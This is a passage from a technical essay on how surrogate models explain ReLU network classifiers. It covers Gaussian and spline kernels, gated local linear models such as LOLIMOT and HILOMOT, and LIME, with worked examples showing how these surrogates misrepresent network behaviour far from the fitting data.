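P(x) is the worst error at x over all functions with a norm of at most 1, when the values at the fitting points are combined in the best possible way (Karvonen and Oates, 2026, *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*). The formula does not use the network's outputs, so P(x) is the same for a network that stays flat outside the data and one that rises steeply.

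In the example, P(x) is 0 at each centre, 0.31 at x = 3.5, 0.92 at x = 5 and 0.9998 at x = 6. Far from the data, all the kernel values in b(x) vanish and only K(x, x) remains, which is 1 for a Gaussian. P(x) has then reached its maximum. The surrogate is practically zero there, so the inequality reduces to

|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖

This inequality holds for every function in the Gaussian native space at every point, with or without data, so the fitting points no longer contribute to it.

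Adding data inside the original range does not restore the guarantee. The standard results bound P(x) in terms of the fill distance, and *Rapid Approximation Prediction for Kriging* (2026) points out that its version applies only when the fill distance is below a critical value. To restore the guarantee, the auditor would have to query the network further out and place new centres there. This is easy with one feature but soon becomes impossible as features are added. A grid with five points per feature, as in the example, needs 5 centres for one feature and about 9.8 million for ten.

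### Why a ReLU network is outside the theory

The inequality requires f to belong to the native space, and a ReLU network does not belong to the Gaussian native space. *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Minh, 2012) shows that every function in that space is a Gaussian multiplied by a power series, so it has derivatives of every order at every point. The slope of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and one such jump is enough to exclude the network.

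The logits of a ReLU network usually grow without limit, which also excludes them from the space. Every member f of the space is bounded, since |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖.

It does not help to restrict attention to a bounded region without kinks. There the network is a linear function plus a constant, and Dette and Zhigljavsky (2021), in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problem*, proved for a large class of smooth kernels that the native space contains no polynomials, not even a non-zero constant. Others had already established this for the Gaussian. Minh's formula shows what goes wrong. For the constant function 1, the squared norm is the sum

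1 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 5/16 + …

Its terms shrink so slowly that the total is infinite. With an infinite ‖f‖, the inequality allows any error at all.

The surrogate can still fit closely where there are data. Karvonen and Oates note that Gaussian sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, but the weights must become more extreme as the fit gets closer. According to Dette and Zhigljavsky, if the target lies outside the native space, the norm of the interpolating model grows without limit as the fitting points fill the region.

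An auditor can get a false error bound by using the surrogate's norm, which is easy to calculate, in place of the network's norm, which is unknown. In the five-bump example, the surrogate's norm is 3.73, so the inequality would limit the error in the lead to 3.73 everywhere. The true error is 4 at x = 8 and 10 at x = 20.

Rougher kernels relax the smoothness condition only a little. The Matérn kernels are a family with adjustable smoothness, and the roughest one in common use is exp(−r/ℓ), where ℓ sets the width. With a single input, this kernel's native space requires only that the squares of the function and its slope have finite integrals, so on a bounded interval it contains ReLU networks. But nearly all real tabular networks have more than three inputs, and with three or more, the general formula for native spaces that Karvonen and Oates give makes the norm infinite for every Matérn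 kernel if the network has a kink along a flat boundary.

### When the error estimate is too small

P(x) reaches its maximum far enough from the data, but with a Gaussian kernel it can stay close to zero for a long way first. P(x)² is also the variance of a Gaussian process, a common statistical model built on the same kernel, and measures the model's uncertainty about f(x). Many software packages display this variance as an error band. Karvonen and Oates computed it over a square from −2 to 2 on each axis, with a grid of data in one corner, between 1 and 2 on each axis. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)) and width ℓ = 2, the variance was essentially zero between 0 and 1, where there were no data, and small over the whole square. With two Matérn kernels, it rose quickly outside the corner with the data.

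Their one-dimensional theorem makes the effect precise. For n fitting points anywhere in an interval of length L,

P(x)² ≤ 2 · (√2 · L/ℓ)^(2n) / n! for every x in the interval

If the interval is twice as long as the width ℓ and there are 30 fitting points, P(x) is at most about 0.003 throughout the interval, even if all the points are clustered at one end.

This is because functions in the Gaussian native space are analytic, so their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. Even 30 closely spaced values therefore give information about such a function some distance away. A ReLU network lacks this property. If the 30 points lie within one linear region, a unit that switches on beyond them leaves all 30 outputs unchanged, so the surrogate and its error band are the same with or without that unit. Karvonen and Oates add that tuning ℓ to the data does not fix this, because a smaller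 ℓ slows the decline of the variance equally inside and outside the data.

They recommend a Matérn kernel of low smoothness as the default. With these kernels, P(x) can approach zero only if fitting points lie arbitrarily close to x, so a small value indicates nearby data. The Gaussian kernel also causes numerical trouble. In their test with points on a unit interval and ℓ = 2, eight points exhausted standard computer precision. Practitioners usually respond by adding a small number to the diagonal of the matrix A, which treats the network's exact outputs as noisy. The resulting surrogate no longer passes through its fitting values, so the inequality for interpolation doesn't cover it.

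### How the choice of kernel affects extrapolation

The proof of Theorem 3.2 works for any kernel that decreases steadily towards zero if we replace exp(−γr²) with that kernel and solve for r. The table gives the resulting values of r for the ten-class example, with each kernel at its standard width.

| Kernel | Formula | Distance at which every class is within 0.01 of equal probability |
|---|---|---|
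| Gaussian | exp(−r²) | 2.16 |
| Roughest common Matérn | exp(−r) | 4.65 |
| Inverse quadratic | 1/(1 + r²) | 10.2 |
| Inverse multiquadric | 1/√(1 + r²) | 105 |
| Thin-plate spline plus linear term | r² · log r | None in general |

With all four decaying kernels, the surrogate's class probabilities approach equality as distance grows, but at very different rates. A surrogate built from inverse multiquadrics can still give one class a high probability at a distance of 20.

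The thin-plate spline is a polyharmonic spline, a type whose kernel grows with distance. As Campagna and Perracchione (2020) explain in *Data-driven extrapolation via feature augmentation based on variably scaled thin plate splines*, the fit includes a polynomial, which is linear for the thin-plate and cubic splines. The kernel weights must satisfy extra conditions so that the kernel part doesn't duplicate the polynomial. For these two splines, the norm depends only on second derivatives, so a straight line has zero norm. The surrogate therefore matches a network exactly if the network is linear over the whole region. Growth no longer puts a function outside the native space, but kinks still do, because the second derivative is infinite at a kink.

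In the five-point example, the cubic spline follows the network's rising confidence quite well. Beyond x = 4 it is exactly a straight line, with a slope of 0.23 against the network's 0.5. The slope is too low because the spline smooths out the bend at x = 3 and has not reached the network's slope by x = 4. The difference in logits keeps growing, from 0.5 at x = 6 to 4.3 at x = 20, but the probabilities converge because both approach 1.

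A thin-plate spline has less freedom when there is more than one input. *On a polyharmonic Dirichlet problem and boundary effects in surface spline approximation* (2017) gives growth rates for such functions. In two dimensions, the kernel part grows no faster than the logarithm of the distance, so the linear term dominates far from the data, and its coefficients are the same in every direction. A ReLU network can have a different linear piece in every outer region. For example, if a network's lead is |x₁|, it rises both to the left and to the right. No single linear term can do that, so the spline must be wrong on at least one side.

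Growth also lets the surrogate be confidently wrong. Suppose the small network has one more unit, max(0, x − 6), which adds twice its value to the logit of class A. No input between 0 and 4 activates it, so all the surrogates stay the same. At x = 10, B's lead is now 5 − 8 = −3, and the probability of B is 0.05. The spline still returns 0.97 and the plain bumps return 0.50, so their squared gaps are 0.85 and 0.20. On the original network, the squared gaps at x = 10 were 0.0007 for the spline and 0.24 for the bumps. A surrogate that returns to equal probabilities has a squared gap of at most 0.25, but a spline's gap can be much smaller or much larger, depending on bends in the network that the fitting data don't reveal.

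Campagna and Perracchione observe that spline extrapolation is usually reliable only for short extensions beyond the data, because the slope at the edge controls everything further out. Their method first fits a simple decay curve to the samples and gives it to the spline as an extra feature. They tested it on functions sampled between 0.1 and 2 and extrapolated no further than 3. The method depends on a good guess about the function's general shape. An auditor fitting a surrogate can instead query the network at a few distant points in each direction that matters.

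A surrogate can also combine Gaussian bumps with a linear term. *Determinantal Point Processes Implicitly Regularize Semi-parametric Regression Problems* (2020) uses a toy function like this, a straight line with one upward bump and one downward bump. The bumps capture local detail and fade out, leaving the line. Such a surrogate extrapolates with a single slope in every direction, as the thin-plate spline does.

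Software defaults often determine how a surrogate extrapolates before anyone considers the question. The interpolator in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, offers eight kernels and uses the thin-plate spline unless the user chooses another. According to DIPY's *Source code for scipy.interpolate._rbfinterp*, the interpolator adds a linear term to that kernel but only a constant to the Gaussian. Changing just the kernel name from the default to the Gaussian therefore turns a surrogate that keeps growing far from its fitting data into one that flattens out.

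### When a reader would notice the mismatch

The activations, which are the values of the individual bumps before weighting, show whether a Gaussian surrogate has any relevant data for an input. In the five-bump example, the plain surrogate gives class B a probability of 0.50 at x = 2 and 0.51 at x = 6. There is a centre at x = 2, with an activation of 1, and the network is also undecided there. At x = 6 the largest activation is 0.018, and the network is 95% confident. The activations can serve as an alarm because they distinguish these two cases, which look almost identical from the probabilities alone.

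Fitting the radial basis functions to the network's probabilities instead of its logits also exposes the mismatch. Far from the centres, the surrogate then gives every class a probability near zero, so the probabilities sum to nearly zero instead of 1. Rescaling the outputs to sum to 1 hides this discrepancy. A softmax hides it too, because it turns ten logits of zero into ten probabilities of 0.1. Some gated surrogates divide the basis functions' activations by their sum, which similarly hides the lack of nearby data.

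A probability of 0.1 for each of ten classes is a normal output for an uncertain classifier, so readers will tend to take it as a description of the network. The mistake is even easier to make when the surrogate includes a constant. The surrogate that returns 44% for B and 56% for A does so for any distant input, but the uneven split looks as though it is based on evidence.

The error matters most when an auditor wants to know whether the network becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues regard low confidence far from the training data as a minimal requirement for a classifier. A Gaussian surrogate meets this requirement because of its own formula, even when the ReLU network it imitates does not. If an applicant had an extremely high income, the network would approve or refuse the application with near certainty, so a rule referring low-confidence cases to a human would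 miss it. A bank that relied on the surrogate might wrongly conclude that the network's confidence would be low and that the rule would catch the application.

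## Surrogates that switch between local linear models

A weighted sum of bumps fails far from its data because every bump falls to zero there. One remedy is a gated surrogate, which replaces each bump's constant weight with a linear function and rescales the bumps so that they always sum to one. Far from the data, it usually reduces to a single linear function, as a ReLU network does along a ray, but it can be the wrong one. If the bumps are Gaussians of unequal width, it may be a function fitted on the opposite side of the data.

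### Local models and gates

A gated surrogate with M local models computes

g(x) = Σ Φ_i(x) · (a_i + b_i · x), summed over i = 1, …, M

where a_i is a constant, b_i is a list of slopes and Φ_i(x) is the gate of local model i. The gates are never negative, and they sum to 1 at every input. A reader gets a short list of linear formulas and a description of where each one applies.

Murray-Smith (1994), in *Local Model Networks and Local Learning*, presented this structure as an extension of radial basis function networks and used it to model a hydraulic robot. Each local model can also be read as a fuzzy rule, with the gate as its IF part and the formula as its THEN part. *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) uses such rules to replace networks trained by reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the rules are easy to interpret only if there are relatively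 few of them.

Two kinds of gate dominate the literature, according to Nguyen, Chamroukhi and Forbes (2018), in *Approximation results regarding the multiple-output mixture of linear experts model*. Gaussian gates divide each bump by the sum of all the bumps:

Φ_i(x) = B_i(x) / Σ B_j(x), with B_i(x) = exp(−(x − m_i)² / (2σ_i²))

Here m_i is the centre of the bump and σ_i its width. With several features, the exponent contains one such term for each. Softmax gates use a linear score for each local model:

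Φ_i(x) = exp(c_i + d_i · x) / Σ exp(c_j + d_j · x)

If all the Gaussians have the same width, the two kinds are the same. Expanding the square in the exponent gives −x²/(2σ²) + m_i·x/σ² − m_i²/(2σ²). The first term is the same for every Gaussian, so it cancels in the division and leaves a score that is linear in x.

Softmax gates suit piecewise linear networks because the inputs for which one linear score exceeds all the others form a convex region with flat sides, like a linear region of a ReLU network. Well inside such a region, one gate is close to 1 and the surrogate is almost linear. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant sharpens the transitions between regions, so the surrogate can approximate a kink as closely as needed.

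Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set and any tolerance above zero, some surrogate with Gaussian gates stays within that tolerance of the function on the whole set. Earlier work had proved this for a single output, and they extended it to several, such as the logits of a classifier. The bounded set can be as large as the auditor wants. But they prove only that such a surrogate exists. Fitting on a small part of the set may produce a different one, and the theorem does not limit its errors elsewhere.

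### The network's own linear models

A ReLU network is itself a collection of local linear models, with gates that are exactly 0 or 1. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) presents software that extracts these models. For each training example, the software records which units are on, then multiplies out the weights to get the exact slopes and constant for the region of inputs that turn on the same units.

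A network with four hidden layers of 40 units needed 64 linear models for a wavy curve with one input and 530 for two concentric circles of points. Trained on 80% of a credit dataset's 9,871 records, it needed 7,423, almost one per training record, and 98.2% of the regions contained only a single record or records of a single class. A list of that many models is too long to read as a summary, so Sudjianto and colleagues merge neighbouring regions with similar coefficients and fold the smallest regions into larger neighbours.

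Their software extracts no models for regions without training data. An auditor who has the weights can still compute the formula for any new input, however unusual, from the pattern of units it activates, and this formula matches the network exactly at that input. Shortening the list creates the risk, because a short list has to reuse each formula outside the region it came from.

Sudjianto and colleagues measured how much worse a region's formula performs when applied to all the data. For the concentric circles, they scored each formula by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The formulas of the five largest regions scored between 0.74 and 0.92 on their own examples but about 0.50, or chance, on the whole training set. On house prices, the largest region's formula had a mean squared error of 0.0025 on its own 20 examples and 0.036 on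 all examples. These scores measure accuracy against true outcomes, not fidelity to the network, but they show how much depends on assigning an input to the right formula.

### LOLIMOT and HILOMOT

Two algorithms associated with Oliver Nelles and his group at the University of Siegen build gated models step by step. LOLIMOT (Local Linear Model Tree) starts with one linear model for the whole range of the data. It then finds the local model with the largest error, tries halving the box that model covers along each feature in turn, and keeps the cut that reduces the error most. After each cut, it fits the two new linear models by weighted least squares. It repeats these steps until the surrogate is accurate enough or has as many local models as a reader can follow. Each box has a Gaussian function at its centre, with a width proportional to the size of the box, and each gate is one of these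 Gaussians divided by the sum of them all.

HILOMOT (Hierarchical Local Model Tree) also splits the worst local model, but it uses numerical optimisation to choose a cut at any position and angle. That suits a ReLU network, whose kinks rarely line up with the feature axes. LOLIMOT needs a staircase of boxes to follow a slanting kink, and the Siegen group describes it as strongly suboptimal when there are many features.

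HILOMOT's gates form a tree. At every split, a sigmoid function sends a share Ψ(x) of the weight down one branch and 1 − Ψ(x) down the other. The gate of a local model is the product of the shares on the path to it. With two splits and three local models, the gates are

Ψ₁ · Ψ₂, Ψ₁ · (1 − Ψ₂) and 1 − Ψ₁

They sum to 1 without any division.

Because the shares are multiplied, a local model deep in the tree may never receive its full weight. Hartmann and Nelles (2009), in *On the Smoothness in Local Model Networks*, deal with this by sharpening the transitions after each split until every gate reaches a chosen level at its own centre. In a test on the curve 1/(0.1 + u), with the level set at 95%, the error fell from 5.49% to 3.79%.

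Nelles's group turned to neural networks in 2021, when Glass, Hilali and Nelles proposed using gated models to shorten the kind of list that Sudjianto and colleagues extract (*Compressing Interpretable Representations of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks using Neuro-Fuzzy Models*). In a later dissertation, Glass developed another algorithm, ReLUMoT, which matched or exceeded existing local model networks at learning static and dynamic processes. The shape of the gates determines how closely a compressed model follows a network on inputs unlike its data, which accuracy on these processes does not measure.

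### How a local model reactivates

Dividing the bumps by their sum changes their shape, with side effects that Shorten and Murray-Smith described in the 1990s. A gate may peak away from its own centre, and a local model may "reactivate", meaning that its gate falls as the input moves away from the centre and then rises again much further out.

A network with one kink is enough to see both effects. Let the target be max(0, x − 2/3), and suppose that the auditor's data lie between 0 and 4/3. The surrogate has two local models, each of which is exactly right on its own side of the kink:

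- the flat model, which always returns 0, with centre 0 and width 0.4
- the sloping model, which returns x − 2/3, with centre 1 and width 0.2

| x | Network | Surrogate | Gate of the sloping model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 4/3 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 5/3 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.00 | 0.0000000003 |

Between 0 and 4/3, the surrogate's error is at most about 0.024. Its output peaks at about 1.01 near x = 1.8 and then falls steeply. At x = 2 its slope is −3.7, while the network's is 1. At x = 3 nearly all the weight is on the flat model, even though its centre is three units away and the sloping model is both nearer and correct. Anyone who takes the gates as a measure of how well a local model applies would conclude that the flat model clearly applies there, because its gate is so close to 1.

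This happens because the division depends only on the ratio of the bumps' heights. At x = 3 the flat model's bump has height exp(−28.1) and the sloping model's has height exp(−50). Both are negligible, but the flat model's bump, which is wider, is more than a billion times higher. The sloping model's gate also peaks at x = 4/3 instead of at its centre, x = 1.

In general, for two bumps with widths σ₁ > σ₂, the logarithm of B₁/B₂ contains the term

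½ · (1/σ₂² − 1/σ₁²) · x²

which is positive and eventually outweighs everything else. Because x is squared, the wider bump takes over on both sides of the data. If the narrower bump lies to the right of the wider one, the changeover on the right happens where the input is equally many widths from both centres:

x = (m₂ · σ₁ − m₁ · σ₂) / (σ₁ − σ₂)

In the example, this gives x = 0.4/0.2 = 2. Widths of 0.25 and 0.2 would give x = 5, and widths of 0.21 and 0.2 would give x = 21. The formula uses only the gates, so an auditor can calculate where a surrogate will switch without running the network.

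With several features, the local model whose bump is widest in a given direction takes over in that direction and in the opposite one. The surrogate ends up with the same linear function on both sides of the data, so it can't match a network that rises on one side and stays flat on the other. The exception is when models tie for the widest bump, in which case the linear terms make the outermost of the tied models take over on each side.

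LOLIMOT produces boxes of unequal width because it keeps halving them where the network bends most. If the data run from 0 to 1 and the algorithm cuts at 0.5 and then at 0.75, the boxes are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 wide. To the right of the data, the rightmost model dominates up to x = 1.5. Beyond that, the leftmost model dominates because its box is the widest. The model fitted where the network bends least therefore determines the surrogate's output far from the data in both directions.

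Local model networks offer some protection because their gates can depend on fewer inputs than their local models do. If the gates use only a person's age, an extreme income cannot cause a switch between local models, although the linear formula still extrapolates with income.

Hartmann and Nelles consider the side effects of normalisation minor for a network's performance but fundamental for its interpretation. This is fair for inputs like those the model was fitted to, but performance also suffers on inputs further out, as the example shows. Hartmann and Nelles also point out that plots of one feature at a time do not show the reactivated regions when the Gaussians are rotated so that their long axes run diagonally across the features.

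A takeover by one local model matters more if the local models depend on one another. Murray-Smith compared two ways of fitting them. Global fitting estimates all the coefficients together and gives the lowest error on the fitting data, but it may do so by balancing large positive coefficients against large negative ones. Local fitting uses only the data near each model's centre. The fit is slightly worse, but each model's formula makes sense by itself. Suppose global fitting produces slopes of 11 and −9, and the two models have equal weight throughout the data, so their average matches a network with a slope of 1. Once one gate goes to 1 outside the data, the surrogate's slope is 11 or −9.

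### Equal widths and further kinks

Giving both bumps in the example the same width prevents the reactivation. With a width of 0.2, the sloping model's gate is 1/(1 + exp(12.5 − 25x)), which rises towards 1 as x increases. The surrogate returns 2.33 at x = 3 and stays correct however large x gets. Hartmann and Nelles confirm that the side effects disappear when all bumps share the same width along each feature.

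Equal widths prevent the reactivation but make the fit worse where there are data. The changeover now happens at x = 0.5, halfway between the centres, while the kink is at 2/3, and the largest error between 0 and 4/3 rises from 0.024 to 0.093. A test on familiar inputs would therefore favour the unequal widths, which fail at x = 3. A softmax gate avoids this trade-off because its constants can move the changeover to 2/3 while the slopes stay the same. The largest error is then 0.011, and there is no reactivation. A HILOMOT surrogate with one split has the same form.

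But the extrapolation is right only because the network happens to stay linear beyond the data. Suppose the network has another unit, max(0, x − 2), which it subtracts from the output. The network is then flat at 1.33 above x = 2. As with the extra unit in the RBF example, this kink doesn't show up in the fitting data, so both surrogates stay the same.

| x | Network with the further kink | Equal widths | Widths 0.4 and 0.2 |
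|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 9.33 | 0.00 |

At x = 3, the surrogate with equal widths is still closer to the network than the reactivated one. From x = 10/3 onwards, the reactivated surrogate is closer, but by accident, because the sloping model's output keeps growing while the network's output has stopped growing.

With more than one feature, the angle of a split also matters. Suppose a network with two features has a single straight kink through the middle of the data, and HILOMOT's split is off by 5 degrees. This is hard to notice near the data, but ten units out, the surrogate's boundary is almost 0.9 units from the network's, and inputs between the two boundaries get the wrong linear model. These inputs lie in two wedges that cover about 3% of all directions, so a test with a few random distant inputs could easily miss them,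 even though the error inside them grows in proportion to distance.

### Gates that are not normalised

Without the division, a gated surrogate is Σ B_i(x) · (a_i + b_i · x). Each bump shrinks far faster than its linear function grows, so the output falls to zero, as in a plain RBF model. In the example with widths of 0.4 and 0.2, the output is correct at x = 1. It drops to 0.17 at x = 4/3, where the network gives 0.67, and is practically zero at x = 2.

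Leaving out normalisation also causes errors between the centres. If we add 5 to the network's output and to both local models, the network returns 5 at x = 0.6, but the two bumps sum to only 0.46 there, so the surrogate without normalisation returns 2.3. Murray-Smith recommends normalising because the output otherwise rises and dips with the sum of the bumps. Where all the local models give the same value, a normalised surrogate returns exactly that value.

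The failure is easier to notice without normalisation, however. At x = 3, the raised network returns 7.33. The surrogate without normalisation returns 0, well below anything the network produced on the auditor's data. The normalised surrogate returns 5, which is also wrong but looks plausible because it is the network's usual output for small x.

As in a plain RBF surrogate, the sum of the bump heights can warn that an input is far from the fitting data. It is 1.04 at x = 1, 0.25 at x = 4/3 and about 6 × 10⁻¹³ at x = 3. Murray-Smith's formula for the normalised gates uses this sum as its denominator, so a program could report it beside each output without extra computation. Beyond about x = 15.4, both bumps in the example are too small for double-precision arithmetic, and a simple program would divide zero by zero, producing an error that also serves as a warning. A program that works with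 logarithms avoids the error and returns the flat model's answer. Softmax and HILOMOT gates have no comparable sum, because their scores don't measure distance from the data.

### Reducing hundreds of explanations to five

*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) builds a switching surrogate from existing explanations. It starts with several hundred local models, typically 500, each fitted around one data point by LIME or a similar method. It runs every local model on every data point and compares the outputs with the black-box model's. A greedy algorithm then selects a few of the local models, called proxies, one at a time, each time adding the one that most improves the chosen objective.

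One objective is the average loss when every point uses its best proxy. Another is coverage:

coverage = share of data points for which at least one proxy is within a tolerance ε of the black-box model

A balanced version weights coverage and loss reduction equally. For all three objectives, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement, and in the experiments it usually came much closer to the optimum.

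The experiments used twelve datasets, six for regression and six for classification, ranging from about 2,000 used cars to 266,000 simulated particle jets. Only four of the black-box models were neural networks, which predicted life expectancy, properties of small molecules (the QM9 dataset), income (Adult) and types of telescope signal. The others were mostly random forests and boosted trees, which do not extrapolate linearly.

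On the datasets in the paper's main comparison, five proxies performed almost as well on held-out data as the full set of 500 local models, or better. Adding more than five improved results little. In a smaller test on four datasets, which reduced 100 LIME explanations to five, the greedy algorithm reached an average coverage of 0.78 to 0.86, against 0.80 to 0.87 for the best possible selection. So between about one point in seven and one in five had no proxy within the tolerance.

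These coverage figures describe the training data, where the procedure can try all five proxies and keep the one that agrees best with the black-box model. For a new input, it has to choose a proxy without the black-box output. Seppäläinen and colleagues find the nearest training point by Euclidean distance and use its proxy. They acknowledge that this has obvious limitations and advise users to choose a distance that fits their data. An input that counts as covered by one proxy can still be assigned another that is badly wrong.

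Held-out results were more mixed than the coverage suggests. For the particle jets, the loss was 0.02 on both training and held-out points. For the molecules, it was about 0.5 on training points and roughly twice that on held-out points. On the Adult data, a single linear model for all inputs had a lower held-out loss than even the full set of local models, although it was within the tolerance on only about 60% of the points.

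These tests were all in distribution, with held-out points drawn from the same datasets as the training points. In a demonstration with four artificial clusters, the test points also came from those clusters. The good results with five proxies therefore apply to familiar inputs, and the proxies' behavior on other inputs has to be inferred from the assignment rule.

The nearest-neighbour rule behaves like a set of Gaussian gates of equal, very small width, with one centre at each training point. It cannot reactivate a model from the far side of the data. Along a ray, the nearest training point eventually stops changing, and the surrogate follows one linear proxy from then on. In the two-model example, any input above 4/3 would get the sloping model. But every input has a nearest training point and so receives a proxy, and the output does not show how far away that point is.

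The proxy chosen for a single point at the edge of the data can then determine every prediction beyond it. Each training point gets the proxy that comes closest to the black-box output at that point, whatever the proxy's slope. Suppose the network returns 0.67 at the training point x = 4/3, and two of the proxies are x − 0.65 and 2 − x. The first is off by 0.02 and the second matches the network, so the point gets the second. At x = 3 that proxy returns −1, while the network returns 2.33. Seppäläinen and colleagues also calculate a score called instability by applying each point's proxy to that point's five nearest neighbours. A proxy that matches the network at only one point would do badly on this score.

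Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) propose a related method, *MASALA*, which chooses the region using the black-box model's behaviour as well as distance. It divides each feature's range into intervals over which the model's predictions are roughly linear. To explain an input, it fits a linear model to the training points that fall in the same interval as that input on every feature. They tested the method on engine wear and air temperature, and measured fidelity on 20 randomly chosen test inputs, so these results also cover only familiar data. If an input has an unusual combination of features, few or no training points will share all its intervals. An auditor could use the number that do to judge how much evidence supports the linear model.

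## LIME and linear surrogates fitted to perturbed inputs

Anwar and colleagues fit their linear models to real training points, whereas LIME generates its fitting data by altering the input it explains. Its weights describe how the network responds to those alterations. Many of the altered inputs would never occur in practice, but people tend to read the weights as describing real cases.

### How LIME builds an explanation

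Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to work with any classifier, so it uses only the classifier's outputs. For a text, it takes four steps:

1. It lists the words in the text and makes many copies, often several thousand, each with a random selection of the words removed.
2. It runs the network on every copy and records the probability of the class in question.
3. It gives each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance from the original text x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
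4. It selects a fixed number of words, usually a handful, and fits a linear model g to them by minimising Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies.

For an image, LIME hides patches of similar pixels instead of removing words. There is no obvious way to remove a feature from a table, so the tabular version draws each numerical feature from a Gaussian based on the training data and each category according to how often it occurs there. The default kernel width σ for a table with n features is ¾√n, or 3 for 16 features. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) consider this too wide to be truly local.

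In an example on the web page *LIME*, a random forest gives a newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and the surrogate gives the words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both words should therefore lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the forest's output does fall to about that. LIME also removed words from the post to fit the surrogate, so the prediction was tested on the same kind of change used for fitting.

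LIME's perturbations cannot produce some changes to an input. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding patches of an image cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the remaining patches are still sepia. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fidelity on the perturbed copies and showing the score to the user, but that score measures agreement only on the fitting distribution.

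### Fitting data unlike any real input

With LIME's default settings for images, the fitting data can be far from the original image. LIME splits the image into roughly 100 patches and makes 1,000 copies, in which each patch has a 50% chance of being replaced by its average colour (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). With exactly 100 patches, about 998 of the copies have between 35 and 65 patches replaced, so practically none resembles the original. The weights LIME gives the copies cannot make up for this, since they only range from 0.74 for a copy with 35 patches replaced to 0.26 for one with 65.

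Garreau and Mardaoui worked out LIME's weights for simple shape detectors. Suppose a detector returns 1 if four particular patches are all visible and 0 otherwise. Each of the four patches then gets a weight of about 1/8, and the other patches get none. If all copies count equally, the surrogate is

g = −3/16 + (1/8) · (number of the four patches that are visible)

For the original image, the surrogate gives 0.31, while the detector gives 1. The squared gap is 0.47, compared with an average of 0.043 over the altered copies. The surrogate picks out the right patches, and Garreau and Mardaoui conclude that LIME's explanations of such detectors are meaningful. But the surrogate's output is a very poor estimate of the detector's output on the image being explained. More copies would not help, because the weights settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows.

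Switching a feature on and off also doesn't test the values in between. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give the example of a model whose output is a sine wave. If the explained input lies one full cycle from zero, the output is 0 both at the original value and when LIME sets the feature to zero. The surrogate fits both points perfectly and gives the feature no weight, although the output swings between −1 and 1 between them.

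Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's altered copies of newsgroup posts differ detectably from the nearest real posts. With samples of 20 or more, the two differed detectably in a statistical test for all 717 explained posts. With samples of 20, the classifier's outputs also differed detectably for 72% of the posts. Larger samples make even small differences detectable, so these percentages do not show how much the differences matter. Rahnama and Boström found that the differences were associated with lower fidelity only in some cases.

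A developer can also build a model that misleads explanations based on altered inputs, a weakness that Garreau and Mardaoui describe as well known.

### Burger's measurements

In November 2026, Burger published three experiments on local surrogates. The first used the two-moons dataset, 2,000 points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Burger trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to separate the classes and chose 50 inputs where it gave the two classes almost equal probability. Burger then drew Gaussian samples around each input, with a standard deviation of 1 along both axes, fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 of them and tested it on another 4,500.

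Burger reports the fidelity loss together with a score called Target-Model Skill, which compares the surrogate with a simple reference model r:

TMS = 1 − D_μ(g, f) / D_μ(r, f)

The reference here always returned the network's average probability over the fitting samples. A score of 1 means the surrogate matches the network exactly, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative score means it does worse.

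| Distance from the explained input | Share of samples | Fidelity loss | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogate was least accurate closest to the input it was meant to explain. At that input, it was off by 19 percentage points on average. The overall loss of 0.054 doesn't reflect this because few samples fall near the input. The crescents together are only about 3 units long, so samples this widely spread cover most of the dataset, and the surrogate has to describe it with one straight boundary. Fitting the surrogate to the network's class labels instead of its probabilities made almost no difference.

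These surrogates were plain logistic regressions, not LIME's weighted linear models. All 50 inputs lay on the network's decision boundary, where its output changes fastest, so the contrast may be smaller elsewhere. The samples at distances above 0.7 come from the same Gaussian as the fitting data, so their low loss doesn't show how well the surrogates match the network on off-distribution inputs.

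The second experiment checked whether artificial samples were plausible or even possible. In a breast cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger added independent noise to both, 66% of the samples were unusually far from real cases, compared with 12% when the noise preserved the correlation. But preserving correlations did not prevent impossible values. With five numerical features from the Adult dataset of US census records, about 73% of the samples broke a physical constraint with either kind of noise. Most people have neither capital gains nor capital losses, and symmetric noise makes each zero negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of samples.

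That 73% comes from simple Gaussian samplers and does not apply to LIME in general. In the third experiment, Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest trained on six Adult features, leaving out capital gains and losses. Only 0.2% of the samples from LIME's own sampler broke a physical constraint. Burger fitted LIME's linear model to several kinds of input, including records resampled from the 150 real ones nearest to the person whose prediction was being explained, and tested each surrogate on the 50 nearest held-out records. A detector based on distances to real records flagged anomalous fitting inputs.

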